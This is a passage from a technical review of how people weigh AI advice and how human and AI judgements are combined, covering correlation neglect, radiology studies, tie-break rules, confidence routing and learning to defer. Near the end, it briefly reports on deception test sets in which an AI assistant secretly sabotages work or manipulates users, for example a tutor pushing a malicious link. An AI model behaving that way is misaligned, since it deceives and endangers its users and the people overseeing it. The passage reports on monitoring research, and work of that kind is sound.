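Easy items provide little information about reliance, because people rarely need to switch on them and small errors in estimated skill distort the reliance estimate much more. An experiment on concurrent advice should therefore include many items that people often get wrong, and enough unaided answers to measure their difficulty well.

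Simulation can also help interpret a null result by showing how large an effect the method could detect. Riedl and Weidmann found no sign that some people gained more from the AI on hard questions while others gained more on easy ones. They added effects of this kind to simulated data and refitted their models 200 times for each effect size. The method detected the effect at least 80% of the time once the effect reached 16% of the variance in people's overall gains, so smaller differences could still exist.

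### When different explanations fit equally well

A model is not identified if different parameter values predict exactly the same data. Collecting more data of the same kind cannot then show which values are right. Skill and switching have this problem when the AI is right, because

$$\theta + (1-\theta)\alpha = 1 - (1-\theta)(1-\alpha),$$

which stays the same if $\theta$ and $\alpha$ trade places. Someone with a 27% chance alone who switches half the time gets the same 63% as someone with a 50% chance who switches 27% of the time. Items that the AI gets wrong separate them, since their chances of being right on those are 13% and 37%.

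Unaided answers to the same items are still useful, because the AI's mistakes tend to fall on items that are hard for people too. If people were equally skilled on the items the AI gets right and the items it gets wrong, subtracting their accuracy with the AI on the second set from their accuracy on the first would give $\alpha$ exactly. But suppose their unaided chance of being correct is 80% where the AI is right and 40% where it is wrong, and they switch to the AI's answer half the time. Their accuracy with the AI is then 90% and 20%, so the subtraction gives a switching probability of 70% instead of 50%.

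The cost-benefit formula is another example. The penalty and the sensitivity affect choices only through the product $\delta(1+\beta)$, so $\beta = 1$ with $\delta = 2$ predicts the same behaviour as $\beta = 3$ with $\delta = 1$. This is not a problem when the experimenter sets the penalty, as Wang and colleagues did. But Lu and colleagues estimate both a perceived penalty and a sensitivity for each type of person, and report that the two tend to rise together. If their model uses these standard payoffs, choices alone cannot support that finding.

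A fitted model can show several signs of the problem. The estimates of two parameters may be strongly correlated, so that one can rise if the other falls. Fits from different starting points may give different parameter values but predict equally well. In a Bayesian model, the estimates may barely differ from the prior, the range of values the researcher assumed before seeing the data, or they may move whenever the prior changes.

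Riedl and Weidmann refitted their model with six sets of priors. The spread in how much people gained from the AI varied only from 1.45 to 1.57 on the log-odds scale. The link between considering what the AI knew and getting better results with it was less secure. Its estimate stayed at about 0.65, but the interval ran from 0.02 to 1.26 under the main priors and included zero under the software's default priors (−0.07 to 1.37).

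## Checking whether people give advice the right weight

A fitted model of reliance describes only how much people follow an AI. Bayes' rule provides a standard for how much they should follow it, and the calculation is easiest in log-odds.

Suppose a radiologist initially thinks a finding is as likely to be present as absent. After studying the X-ray, she puts the probability at 70%, and an AI puts it at 80%. Her log-odds are $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ and the AI's are $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. If their evidence is independent, the log-odds add up to 2.23, so she should raise her probability to 90%. This is higher than either estimate because two separate pieces of evidence point the same way.

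Now suppose the AI has already taken account of everything she saw. Her 70% adds no new information, so the right answer is the AI's 80%. If she still adds the log-odds and reaches 90%, she has counted her own evidence twice, an error called correlation neglect.

The opposite mistake is to move too little. If her evidence and the AI's are independent but she gives the AI's only a quarter of its proper weight, she reaches 77% instead of the correct 90%. Giving the AI's evidence too little weight relative to one's own is called own-information bias.

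The two errors can cancel out, but only by luck. When the AI's evidence includes hers, a weight of 39% on the AI's log-odds takes her to 80%. If the AI had said 50%, the right answer would be 50%, but she would stay at 70% whatever weight she used, because the AI's log-odds would be zero.

When the starting probability isn't 50%, both judgements already include it, so one copy has to come out:

$$\ell_{combined} = \ell_H + \ell_{AI} - \ell_0,$$

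where $\ell_0$ is the log-odds before anyone looks at the case. This matters most for rare conditions. In an example from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a physician and an AI each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83%.

### Radiologists and an AI from 2019

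Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026; working paper 2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked for both errors among the 227 radiologists in the Collab-CXR data. The radiologists read chest X-rays with or without the AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history. The AI, CheXpert, was a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 X-rays. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and saw its output for 50 example patients. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

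With the panel of five experts as the answer key, the AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A regression that combined the AI's predictions with the radiologists' had an AUC of 0.88. But the AI's lead depends heavily on the answer key. When the researchers built the key from other participants' readings instead, the AI was more accurate than only 43% to 48% of the radiologists.

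The AI did not improve the radiologists' average performance. With the image alone, their probabilities were on average 22.6 points away from the panel's yes or no answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. Adding the AI's predictions increased this error by 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.4, so any true improvement was probably less than half a point. Martin, who scored yes/no answers, found a small average gain in the same data. Clinical history reduced the error by 0.9 points. The radiologists did not ignore the AI, since the average gap between their probabilities and its predictions shrank from 21 points to 17.

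The average effect is near zero because gains and losses offset each other. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when its prediction was in the middle of the range. Own-information bias alone can't explain the losses, because someone whose only error is giving the AI too little weight still moves in the right direction, though not far enough, and so still benefits.

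Correlation neglect can explain them. About 15% of these findings were present. Suppose a radiologist and an AI both put the probability of one at 35% because of the same faint shadow. The right answer is still 35%. But 35% is well above 15%, so a radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as new evidence will raise her estimate, to 62% if she gives it full weight. If she gives it only about a quarter of full weight, which is too little, she will still overshoot, to 42%.

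### The estimated weights

To measure the errors, Agarwal and colleagues fitted the equation

$$\text{final log-odds} = d \times \text{own log-odds} + b \times \text{AI's evidence}.$$

A perfect Bayesian has $b = d = 1$. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the AI's evidence in two ways, first as what it added to the radiologist's own information and then as what it would be worth if it were independent of that information. The version that assumed independence fitted the radiologists' behaviour far better, which points to correlation neglect. In that version $b$ was 0.26 and $d$ was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight. The researchers call this "automation neglect".

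They then sorted the unaided readings by the expected effect of double counting, and compared the change in error with the changes predicted by the fitted model and by an ideal Bayesian.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Observed change in error | Fitted model | Ideal Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, not too far | 25% | −9.5 | −1.8 | −20.8 |
| Moves the right way, perhaps too far | 52% | +3.2 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
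| Moves the wrong way | 23% | +4.2 | +2.3 | −8.5 |

The fitted model predicts the right direction of change in every row but underestimates the size. The ideal column shows an average improvement of nearly 8 points, weighted by group size. Some of that may come from correcting the radiologists' own miscalibration, which wouldn't require an AI. The sorting also depends on a single noisy reading, so part of the observed changes may be variation between readings. The contrast between confident and uncertain AI predictions doesn't have this problem, because the AI's prediction for each image is fixed. The researchers did not preregister the model of weights.

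### What dividing the cases would gain

Because the radiologists combined the evidence badly, Agarwal and colleagues asked whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI. They based this choice on the AI's prediction and set the cost of a radiologist's reading at \$10.

For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than \$100. If a missed finding is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. An unaided radiologist makes mistakes equivalent to 12.4 missed findings per 100 cases, counting a false alarm as about half a miss. The most accurate way of dividing cases between radiologists and the AI would lower that figure and save \$4.90 of reading time per case. If radiologists combined the evidence ideally, many more cases should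 go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

CheXpert is seven years old. A current AI would probably beat more of the radiologists and make fewer uncertain predictions, so these shares are out of date. The estimates of how people weigh advice may stay accurate for longer because they describe people rather than a particular AI.

Later studies of the same radiologists have mostly examined who benefits, with the mixed results of Yu and Martin described earlier. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* raises doubts about the log-odds rule itself. In its main experiment, 377 people did Caplin and colleagues' face-judging task, giving a probability before and after an AI's recommendation. Under the log-odds rule, advice that moves someone from 50% to 80% should move someone who started at 2% only to 8%. Instead, people changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a firm belief.

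The log-odds rule captured 42% of the predictable variation in how people updated. A simpler rule captured 91%. Under this rule, people keep their estimate if the AI agrees with it and otherwise move part of the way towards 50%. The log-odds rule fitted about a third of the participants better than a more flexible version of the simpler rule did. A re-analysis of the radiologists found hints of the same pattern when the AI was fairly certain. Agarwal and colleagues had found similar decision cut-offs with a more flexible model, so the log-odds rule may still be adequate for predicting yes/no decisions. But the weight of 0.26 is best understood as an average, which radiologists probably don't apply to every case.

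### Two thresholds for AI capability

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* sets out what correlation neglect implies as AI improves. It treats evidence as a pool of equally informative cues, such as a shadow on an X-ray or a test result. The person and the AI each have some of these cues, and the more cues each has, the stronger their evidence. The overlap, $\lambda$, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the AI has ten cues and the person has six of them, $\lambda$ is 0.6.

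The effect of the AI then splits into two parts:

$$\text{reduction in error} = \text{added information} - \text{distortion}.$$

Added information is how much the AI would reduce the error of someone who combined the evidence perfectly. Distortion is the extra error caused by how the person actually combines it. If distortion is larger than added information, the AI increases the person's error.

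The framework calculates this for someone who estimates a number, trusts the AI fully and treats all the AI's evidence as new. The table applies the framework's formulas to a case where the person's evidence and the knowledge everyone starts with both have strength 1, and the overlap is 70%. The figures are average squared errors, so lower is better.

| AI's strength | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Ideal combination |
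|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.514 | 0.489 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.459 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.470 | 0.431 |

The weak AI's information brings a gain of 0.011, but double counting causes a loss of 0.025, so the person does better without it. With the AI of equal strength, the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. With the strongest AI, the person still benefits from the help, but the AI alone does better than the pair.

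Two thresholds separate these outcomes. Let $\tau_0$, $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ be the strengths of the starting knowledge, the person's evidence and the AI's. Help starts to pay when $\tau_A$ exceeds

$$\tau_{help} = (\tau_0 + \tau_H)(2\lambda - 1),$$

or at once if the overlap is below 50%. The AI alone beats the pair when $\tau_A$ exceeds

$$\tau_{alone} = m + \sqrt{m^2 + \frac{\tau_H(\tau_0 + \tau_H)}{2\lambda}}, \qquad \text{where } m = \frac{\tau_H}{4\lambda} - \frac{\tau_0}{2}.$$

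For the same person, the thresholds are as follows.

| Overlap | Help starts to pay at | AI should decide alone from |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 2.56 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Greater overlap narrows the range from both ends. More of the AI's evidence is evidence the person already has and will count again, so the AI must be stronger to make up for the double counting, and it overtakes the pair sooner as it improves. At 75% overlap or more, the range disappears and it is best to use the better of the two alone. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI, so the second threshold exists only because of the distortion.

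### How well the assumptions hold

The framework assumes that, apart from double counting, people give the AI full weight. The radiologists did not. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, analysed 2,199 answers from ChatBench, a dataset in which people answered questions before and after seeing a response from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. People gave the AI about 29% of the ideal weight (interval 25% to 32%). The subjects and AI models match those in Riedl and Weidmann's chat data, so the two analyses are probably not independent evidence.

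That estimate probably makes people look more stubborn than they were. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence by how often the AI got each question right in up to 50 attempts, but the participants saw only one response and could not have known that figure.

In Kong and colleagues' version for yes/no decisions, a weak AI harms someone who neglects the overlap only if $\lambda > 1 - \beta/2$, where $\lambda$ is the overlap and $\beta$ is the weight they give the AI. This threshold is 50% at full weight and 86% at a weight of 0.285. Giving the AI too little weight therefore protects people from double counting, but it also means that the AI alone outperforms the pair sooner. With GPT-4o, the pairs scored 85.1% and the AI alone 88.4%. With Llama, the pairs scored 79.5% and the AI alone 78.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

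Complete correlation neglect is also doubtful. It fits the radiologists best, but Kong and colleagues reject it for ChatBench. They can't tell how much of the overlap people noticed, because the overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. A radiologist and an image classifier look at the same picture, so double counting is likely to matter much more in radiology than in these quizzes.

The framework also treats overlap as a stable feature of the task. If a better AI draws more cues from the same pool, the share that the person already knows stays about the same. But the overlap differed between the two AIs on the same kinds of question, and was lower for the stronger model. It also varied by subject, from about 20% in maths to almost none in moral reasoning. Anyone using the thresholds should measure the overlap again when the AI changes.

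Finally, the prediction that AI will eventually do better alone depends on people never getting better at using it. In the hospital study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists' response to the AI's flags changed considerably within two years. This doesn't show that they learned to allow for overlap, but it makes it harder to assume that people combine evidence by a fixed rule.

### Telling the errors apart

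To tell the errors apart, a practitioner needs, for each case, the person's probability without the AI, the AI's probability, the person's probability with the AI, and the right answer. Two regressions then give a first diagnosis. One predicts the right answers from the person's unaided log-odds and the AI's log-odds, and its coefficients estimate the ideal weights. The other predicts the person's final log-odds from the same two inputs, and its coefficients give the weights the person used.

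In the opening example, if the evidence is independent, the ideal weights on the radiologist's and the AI's log-odds are 1 and 1, so using 1 and 0.25 is own-information bias. If the AI's evidence includes hers, the ideal weights are 0 and 1, so using 1 and 1 is correlation neglect. Random variation in the unaided readings makes people's weight on their own evidence look smaller than it is. Agarwal and colleagues corrected for this by using other radiologists' readings of the same X-ray.

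Yes/no decisions are harder to interpret because they reveal only the ratio of the two weights. Suppose an AI's evidence is 1.5 times as strong as the person's, and it shares half of its cues with the person. According to Kong and colleagues' formulas, the AI's log-odds should get twice the weight of the person's. Someone who ignores the overlap gives the two equal weight, but so does someone who accounts for the overlap and then halves the AI's weight. Pairing the same people with a second AI that shares no cues with them distinguishes the two explanations.

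| Weight on the AI relative to own evidence | Ideal | Neglects the overlap | Halves the AI's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with half its cues shared | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AI with no shared cues | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A person who neglects overlap treats both AIs alike, while one with own-information bias adjusts for the overlap but gives both AIs too little weight. The method works poorly if the two AIs overlap with the person by similar amounts, as they did in ChatBench.

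A simpler sign of double counting is the direction in which people move. Own-information bias makes people move too little. If people with a low weight on the AI still move past the right answer, or away from it, they are probably double counting. The cases to check are those where the AI is unsure but its prediction is well above the base rate.

### Matching the remedy to the error

Correcting own-information bias means getting people to give the AI more weight, and how to do that depends on the cause. Moehring says in an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight almost entirely because they undervalued it. The fact-checkers mentioned earlier were overconfident, so people like them need feedback on their own accuracy. People like the radiologists need better evidence of when the AI is right.

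Telling people the AI's overall accuracy is unlikely to be enough to make them give its advice the right weight. This barely changed how people updated in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, where they already had a roughly correct idea of the AI's accuracy. The radiologists had also read about CheXpert's performance and studied 50 examples, and they still gave its advice a quarter of the right weight.

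The benefit also depends on how good the AI is. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the person's answer and the AI's whenever they disagreed, using the person's confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, while people did so in 70%, and it raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than people. People could read the AI's reasoning, which the rule did not use.

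Correlation neglect can be addressed by reducing the overlap between the person's information and the AI's, or by making that overlap visible. Moehring suggests training AI on what people miss rather than for the highest accuracy on its own. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports his view that a slightly weaker AI with independent information can sometimes help a team more. The February framework's formulas are consistent with this. For the person in the tables above, the error would be 0.470 with an AI of strength 1.3 and 70% overlap, but 0.385 with an AI of strength 0.6 and no overlap. The case is still mainly theoretical, since the house-price experiment by Guo and colleagues found only weak evidence that people use complementary information unless someone points it out.

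When people make both errors, the order in which they are corrected matters. For example, a yes/no task might have 90% overlap and an AI 0.7 times as strong as the person. In Kong and colleagues' model, this AI helps someone who neglects the overlap if they give the AI half weight, but harms them if they give it full weight. A hospital that persuaded its radiologists to trust such an AI more, without first dealing with the overlap, would make their decisions worse.

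## Choosing a rule for combining the judgements

People find it hard to give advice the right weight, so an organisation can take the weighting out of their hands. It can collect the person's answer separately and use a rule to combine it with the AI's, or it can send each case to whichever is more likely to get it right. The four main arrangements differ in what the person has to do.

| Arrangement | What the person does | What favours it |
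|---|---|---|
| AI as adviser | Answers, and judges when the AI is right | High advice discernment |
| Independent aggregation | Answers without seeing the AI's answer | Unaided accuracy close to the AI's, and little overlap in errors |
| Routing by confidence | Answers the items on which the AI is unsure | AI confidence that picks out items where people do better |
| Learned deferral | Answers the items that a trained rule sends | Many past answers from the same people, whose strengths vary by type of case |

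Using the AI as an adviser requires the most of the person, who must tell good advice from bad. In the earlier example, a 70%-accurate person advised by an 80%-accurate AI reached only about 75%, because people usually rejected correct advice that contradicted them. The other arrangements don't require this skill, and a trial on past cases can show whether the conditions they do require are met.

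### Combining separate answers with a model

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that combines a person's answer with an AI's scores. The model assumes that the person and the AI each have a hidden score for every possible label. The right label's score is higher than the others by $a$ on average, with random noise of size $\sigma$. The person's and the AI's scores for the same label have a correlation of $\rho$.

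The AI reports a probability for every label. The person gives one label and rates their confidence as low, medium or high. The model links this rating to the hidden scores with the ordered-probit method described earlier. It learns all these quantities from cases with known answers, then calculates the most probable label for each new case.

The accuracy of the combination depends on a single number, the strength of the combined evidence:

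$$r_{HM} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{a_H^2 + a_M^2 - 2\rho\, a_H a_M}{1 - \rho^2}},$$

where $a_H$ belongs to the person and $a_M$ to the machine. For either of them alone, the strength is $a/\sigma$. On a two-option question, a strength of $r$ gives an accuracy of $\Phi(r/\sqrt{2})$, so a 70%-accurate person has a strength of 0.74 and an 80%-accurate AI has a strength of 1.19. Their combined accuracy depends on the correlation.

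| Correlation between their scores | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83.9% |
| 0.33 | 81.1% |
| 0.62 | 80.0% |

The person adds nothing at a correlation of 0.62, which is the ratio of the weaker strength to the stronger (0.74/1.19). This correlation falls as the gap in accuracy widens. If the AI were 95% accurate, the same person would add nothing at a correlation of 0.32 and less than one point at a correlation of zero. These figures are upper limits, because the formula assumes that the model receives the person's full scores.

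Steyvers and colleagues tested the model on 4,800 noisy photographs, which 145 people and five image-recognition networks sorted into 16 categories. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, but about 0.7 between two people or two networks. A person and a network therefore often did better together than two people or two networks, as long as their accuracies were similar. Adding a network to a person could help more than adding a second person, even when the network was less accurate than people.

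That is the study's definition of complementarity, which differs from beating both the person alone and the AI alone. Together, the 70%-accurate person and the 80%-accurate AI in the table score 81.1% at a correlation of 0.33, which beats the AI alone. But two 80%-accurate AIs with a correlation of 0.71 would score 81.9%. Where a second model is cheap, it is worth testing as an alternative to the person.

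Using confidence made the combined judgements much more accurate. On the noisiest images, the combination was right 74.8% of the time when the model used people's confidence ratings and the AI's confidence scores, and corrected for each side's typical mistakes. Accuracy fell to 73.8% without the people's ratings, to 70.1% without the AI's scores, and to 63.6% with only the labels. Asking people how sure they are takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing for anyone who collects separate answers. The networks are long out of date, but the condition on accuracy and correlation doesn't depend on them.

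### Letting a second person break ties

Unlike the Bayesian model, the rule that Berger and colleagues studied doesn't need cases with known answers to learn from. One person and the AI answer separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides between them. This is a majority vote of two people and an AI, except that the second person votes only when their vote could change the result.

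They compared this rule with AI advice on ten datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting re-arrests. The tie-break rule was more accurate in every dataset, by 4.45 points on average (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The gain ranged from almost nothing on beer reviews to 6.6 points on fake hotel reviews.

Berger and colleagues only simulated the rule, by pairing answers that people had already given without AI. The rule also had an advantage over AI advice, because it used a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. (The results section gives the lower figure as 22%, but the discussion and appendix give 20%.) They didn't test AI advice combined with a second opinion, so their results can't show how much of the gain came from the extra person.

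The rule did worse than advice in three situations:

- **People were close to guessing.** People working alone were right about 51% of the time on the hotel reviews. In some versions of that experiment, participants saw the AI's prediction along with its accuracy or an explanation, and their accuracy was up to 6 points higher than the rule's.
- **The tie-breaker was weak.** With a tie-breaker from the least accurate third of people, the rule was 1 to 3 points worse than advice. With one from the most accurate third, it was 6 to 17 points better.
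- **The AI was wrong.** On these cases, the rule was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice. It came out ahead overall because it was 10 points more accurate when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time.

The last weakness matters most where the AI's mistakes do more harm than people's.

For the 70% person and the 80% AI, suppose that the tie-breaker is also 70% accurate and that all errors are independent. The rule is then right on

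$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 82.6\%$$

of cases. The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the other two, only one of them is right and the tie-breaker agrees with that one.

Real tie-breakers did worse when the AI was wrong. They backed a correct AI in 71% of disagreements but rejected a wrong one in only 47%, probably because cases that fool the AI tend to fool people too. Putting those rates into the example gives

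$$0.56 + 0.14 \times 0.47 + 0.24 \times 0.71 = 79.6\%,$$

which is no better than the AI alone. This is only an illustration, because it keeps the shares of agreement and disagreement from the independent case, and overlapping errors would change those too.

The study's pooled figures support the same conclusion. The AI disagreed with the first person and was right on 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong on 13%. Both were right on about 56%. With the observed tie-break rates, the rule would be right on about 56 + 15 + 6 = 77% of cases, the same as the AI. Results varied between datasets, and the rule beat the AI in some of them. But on average, the evidence that the rule improves on advice is stronger than the evidence that it improves on the AI.

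The rule also works less well when the AI is more accurate, because two people who agree always outvote it. If errors are independent, outvoting the AI improves accuracy only when the square of one person's odds of being right is greater than the AI's odds. A 70%-accurate person has odds of 7 to 3, and squaring them gives about 5.4 to 1, which matches an AI that is about 84% accurate. Two 70%-accurate people would make the results worse if the AI were more accurate than that.

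### Routing by confidence

Routing uses only one side's answer for each item. Three simple rules are common:

- **Threshold:** use the AI's answer if its confidence is at least $T$, and otherwise the person's.
- **Comparison:** use the AI's answer if its calibrated confidence is higher than the person's, and otherwise the person's.
- **Both:** use the person's answer only if the AI's confidence is below $T$ and no higher than the person's.

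With the threshold rule, the person answers only the items that the AI passes to them. The comparison rule needs the person's answer and confidence on every item, so it saves them no work unless a model of their skill can predict their confidence.

The gain over the AI alone comes entirely from the items that go to people:

$$\text{gain} = s \times (\text{people's accuracy on those items} - \text{AI's accuracy on those items}),$$

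where $s$ is the share of items that go to people.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, successfully used a threshold when fact-checking sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Their AI rater searched the web for evidence and judged each sentence 50 times. Its final answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave that verdict.

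Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right on 87.7% and the majority vote of several people on 80.6%. The researchers sent people the 280 sentences (14.6%) on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On these, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. This 10.8-point advantage on 14.6% of the sentences raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the reported gain is probably a little too high. However, the combined judgements beat the AI alone across a range of thresholds, so the improvement doesn't depend on one particular value.

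They then tested nine forms of AI help on the low-confidence sentences. Only showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, clearly improved their overall accuracy. Individual accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. People improved where the AI's hidden verdict was right (from 71.3% to 79.3%) and did no worse where it was wrong (61.5% without help and 64.0% with it). When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did even better where the verdict was right, but clearly worse than unaided people where it was wrong.

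Combining routing with this evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of the increase, because the final experiment was open to people who had taken part before. In a later round, unaided individuals improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and routing to unaided people gave 90.3% accuracy. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's verdict and confidence alongside everything else made people less accurate. Organisations using this kind of help should therefore keep checking whether their staff still need it.

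### A broader test with almost no gain

Xu and colleagues tried routing on a wider range of tasks. They used 634 of their 1,586 questions to set the thresholds and the other 952 to test them. The best rules scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, a difference of about four questions. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing would have scored 77.8%. The rules achieved only about a twentieth of the possible gain, and the AI answered at least 93% of the questions.

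Xu and colleagues blame much of the problem on the AI's confidence, which they describe as similar for right and wrong answers. Their detailed results are more mixed. On 191 questions chosen for low confidence, the best confidence measure had a good AUROC of 0.81. But the questions came from eight test sets that varied widely in difficulty, so the measure may partly have been separating easy sets from hard ones. That would help little with routing, because the researchers set most thresholds separately for each test set.

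On the three deception tests, all 39 versions of confidence tested had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. This was especially unfortunate because people had more to contribute on two of these tests. On SHADE-Arena, where the task is to judge whether an AI assistant is secretly sabotaging its work, the human majority and the AI disagreed on 60% of items.

The type of case might be a better signal than confidence. In Hidden Agenda, where an assistant may be manipulating its user, people caught social manipulation that the AI missed, such as attempts to get a researcher's email address. The AI caught technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links. Among the web fact-finding questions, all 12 that only people got right could be answered with a single search. A rule could use these patterns, but they come from a few questions that the researchers had already examined,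 so the rule would need testing on new ones.

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on low-confidence questions, setting aside 122 of them for testing. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions where the AI's main answer was right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. When the AI's main answer was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be due to chance, and people adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time.

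In the second, the AI split each question into about nine subtasks, answered those it was confident about, left the rest to people, and then combined the answers. This worked best when the subtasks were independent. On web fact-finding questions, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, a difference of only two questions out of 20.

Splitting questions into subtasks produced no right answers on any of the three deception tests. In one conversation, an AI gardening tutor was secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The AI that split the question wrote ten subtasks about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Across all 122 questions, splitting lowered majority-vote accuracy from 35.2% to 29.5%.

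Neither kind of help raised accuracy on the full test above the 69.3% that routing achieved with unaided people. The participants were laypeople who could consult other AI tools, which may have made their errors more like the AI's. Experts working without AI might have contributed more, especially on the science questions.

### Why good calibration is not enough

Carla, in the earlier example, was perfectly calibrated but gave every answer the same confidence. If an AI did the same, a threshold couldn't pick out its doubtful answers, so routing needs confidence discrimination as well as calibration.

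Even that may not be enough. Suppose an AI reports 90% confidence on 60 items and 65% on another 40, and is perfectly calibrated at both levels. Two people are each 70% accurate overall but have different strengths.

| | Right on the 60 confident items | Right on the 40 unsure items | Accuracy alone | Accuracy if this person answers the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 54 | 26 | 80% | – |
| First person | 42 | 28 | 70% | 82% |
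| Second person | 48 | 22 | 70% | 76% |

Sending the items the AI is unsure about to the first person adds 2 points, while sending them to the second loses 4. The AI's confidence is equally good in both cases. The second person does worse because they struggle with the same items as the AI.

The main difference between the two studies is probably how well people did on the items where the AI was unsure. In Jain's study, the AI's accuracy on these items was 27 points below its overall level, while people's was only 9 points below theirs. In Xu's study, people's accuracy fell along with the AI's, and they were still slightly less accurate than the AI on the low-confidence questions. Before adopting a threshold, an organisation should plot people's accuracy and the AI's against the AI's confidence, because no threshold will help if the two lines never cross.

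### Learning when to defer

A threshold on the AI's confidence takes no account of who will answer the routed items. Learning to defer adds this information by training the routing rule on a record of the person's past answers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier $h(x)$, which answers case $x$, together with a routing function $r(x)$, which equals 1 if the case goes to the person. The goal is to minimise the share of final answers that are wrong:

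$$L(h, r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[h(x) \neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x) = 0] + \mathbf{1}[m \neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x) = 1]\big].$$

Here $y$ is the right answer, $m$ is the person's answer, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term counts the AI's mistakes on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the person's mistakes on the cases they receive.

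The best rule is to defer to the person whenever they are at least as likely as the AI to be right, given the case's features. If the person has a 78% chance of being right and the AI 72%, the case should go to the person. The objective can also include a penalty for using the person's time. If that penalty is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, the AI should keep the case, because deferring would reduce the chance of a mistake by only 6 percentage points, and it would need to be at least 10 to justify asking.

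A simpler method is to train the AI as usual, use a second model to estimate the person's chance of being right, and compare that with the AI's chance of being right. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the AI has limited capacity, because it may use that capacity on cases the person already handles well. For example, suppose cases are split evenly between type A, where the person is 95% accurate, and type B, where the person is 60% accurate.

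| How the AI is trained | AI on type A | AI on type B | AI alone | Person takes A, AI takes B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For its own accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Together with the routing rule | 60% | 90% | 75% | 92.5% |

The pair does better with the second AI, even though that AI is worse alone. This advantage should shrink as AI models become more capable, because a model that can learn both types well doesn't need to specialise in one.

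The objective is hard to minimise directly, because the count of mistakes jumps when an answer changes and is flat everywhere else. Mozannar and Sontag therefore train on a smooth substitute that treats "defer" as one more possible answer:

$$-\log p_y - \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log p_{defer},$$

where $p_y$ and $p_{defer}$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the right answer and to deferring. If the person got a training case right, the model can reduce its loss by moving towards the right answer or towards deferring. If the person got it wrong, only the right answer helps. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss leads to the best rule if the model is flexible enough and has enough data.

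Later work has tried to account for the limits of real models. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a 2023 finding that this loss can miss a perfect solution even when the model can represent it. The paper studies losses meant to avoid this while keeping the original guarantee.

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the problem to several experts, who may be people or other AI models, each with their own cost. It also covers a two-stage version, in which the AI is already trained and only the routing rule is learned. This version is more practical for organisations that use a commercial model they can't retrain, although they lose the benefit of training the AI and the routing rule together.

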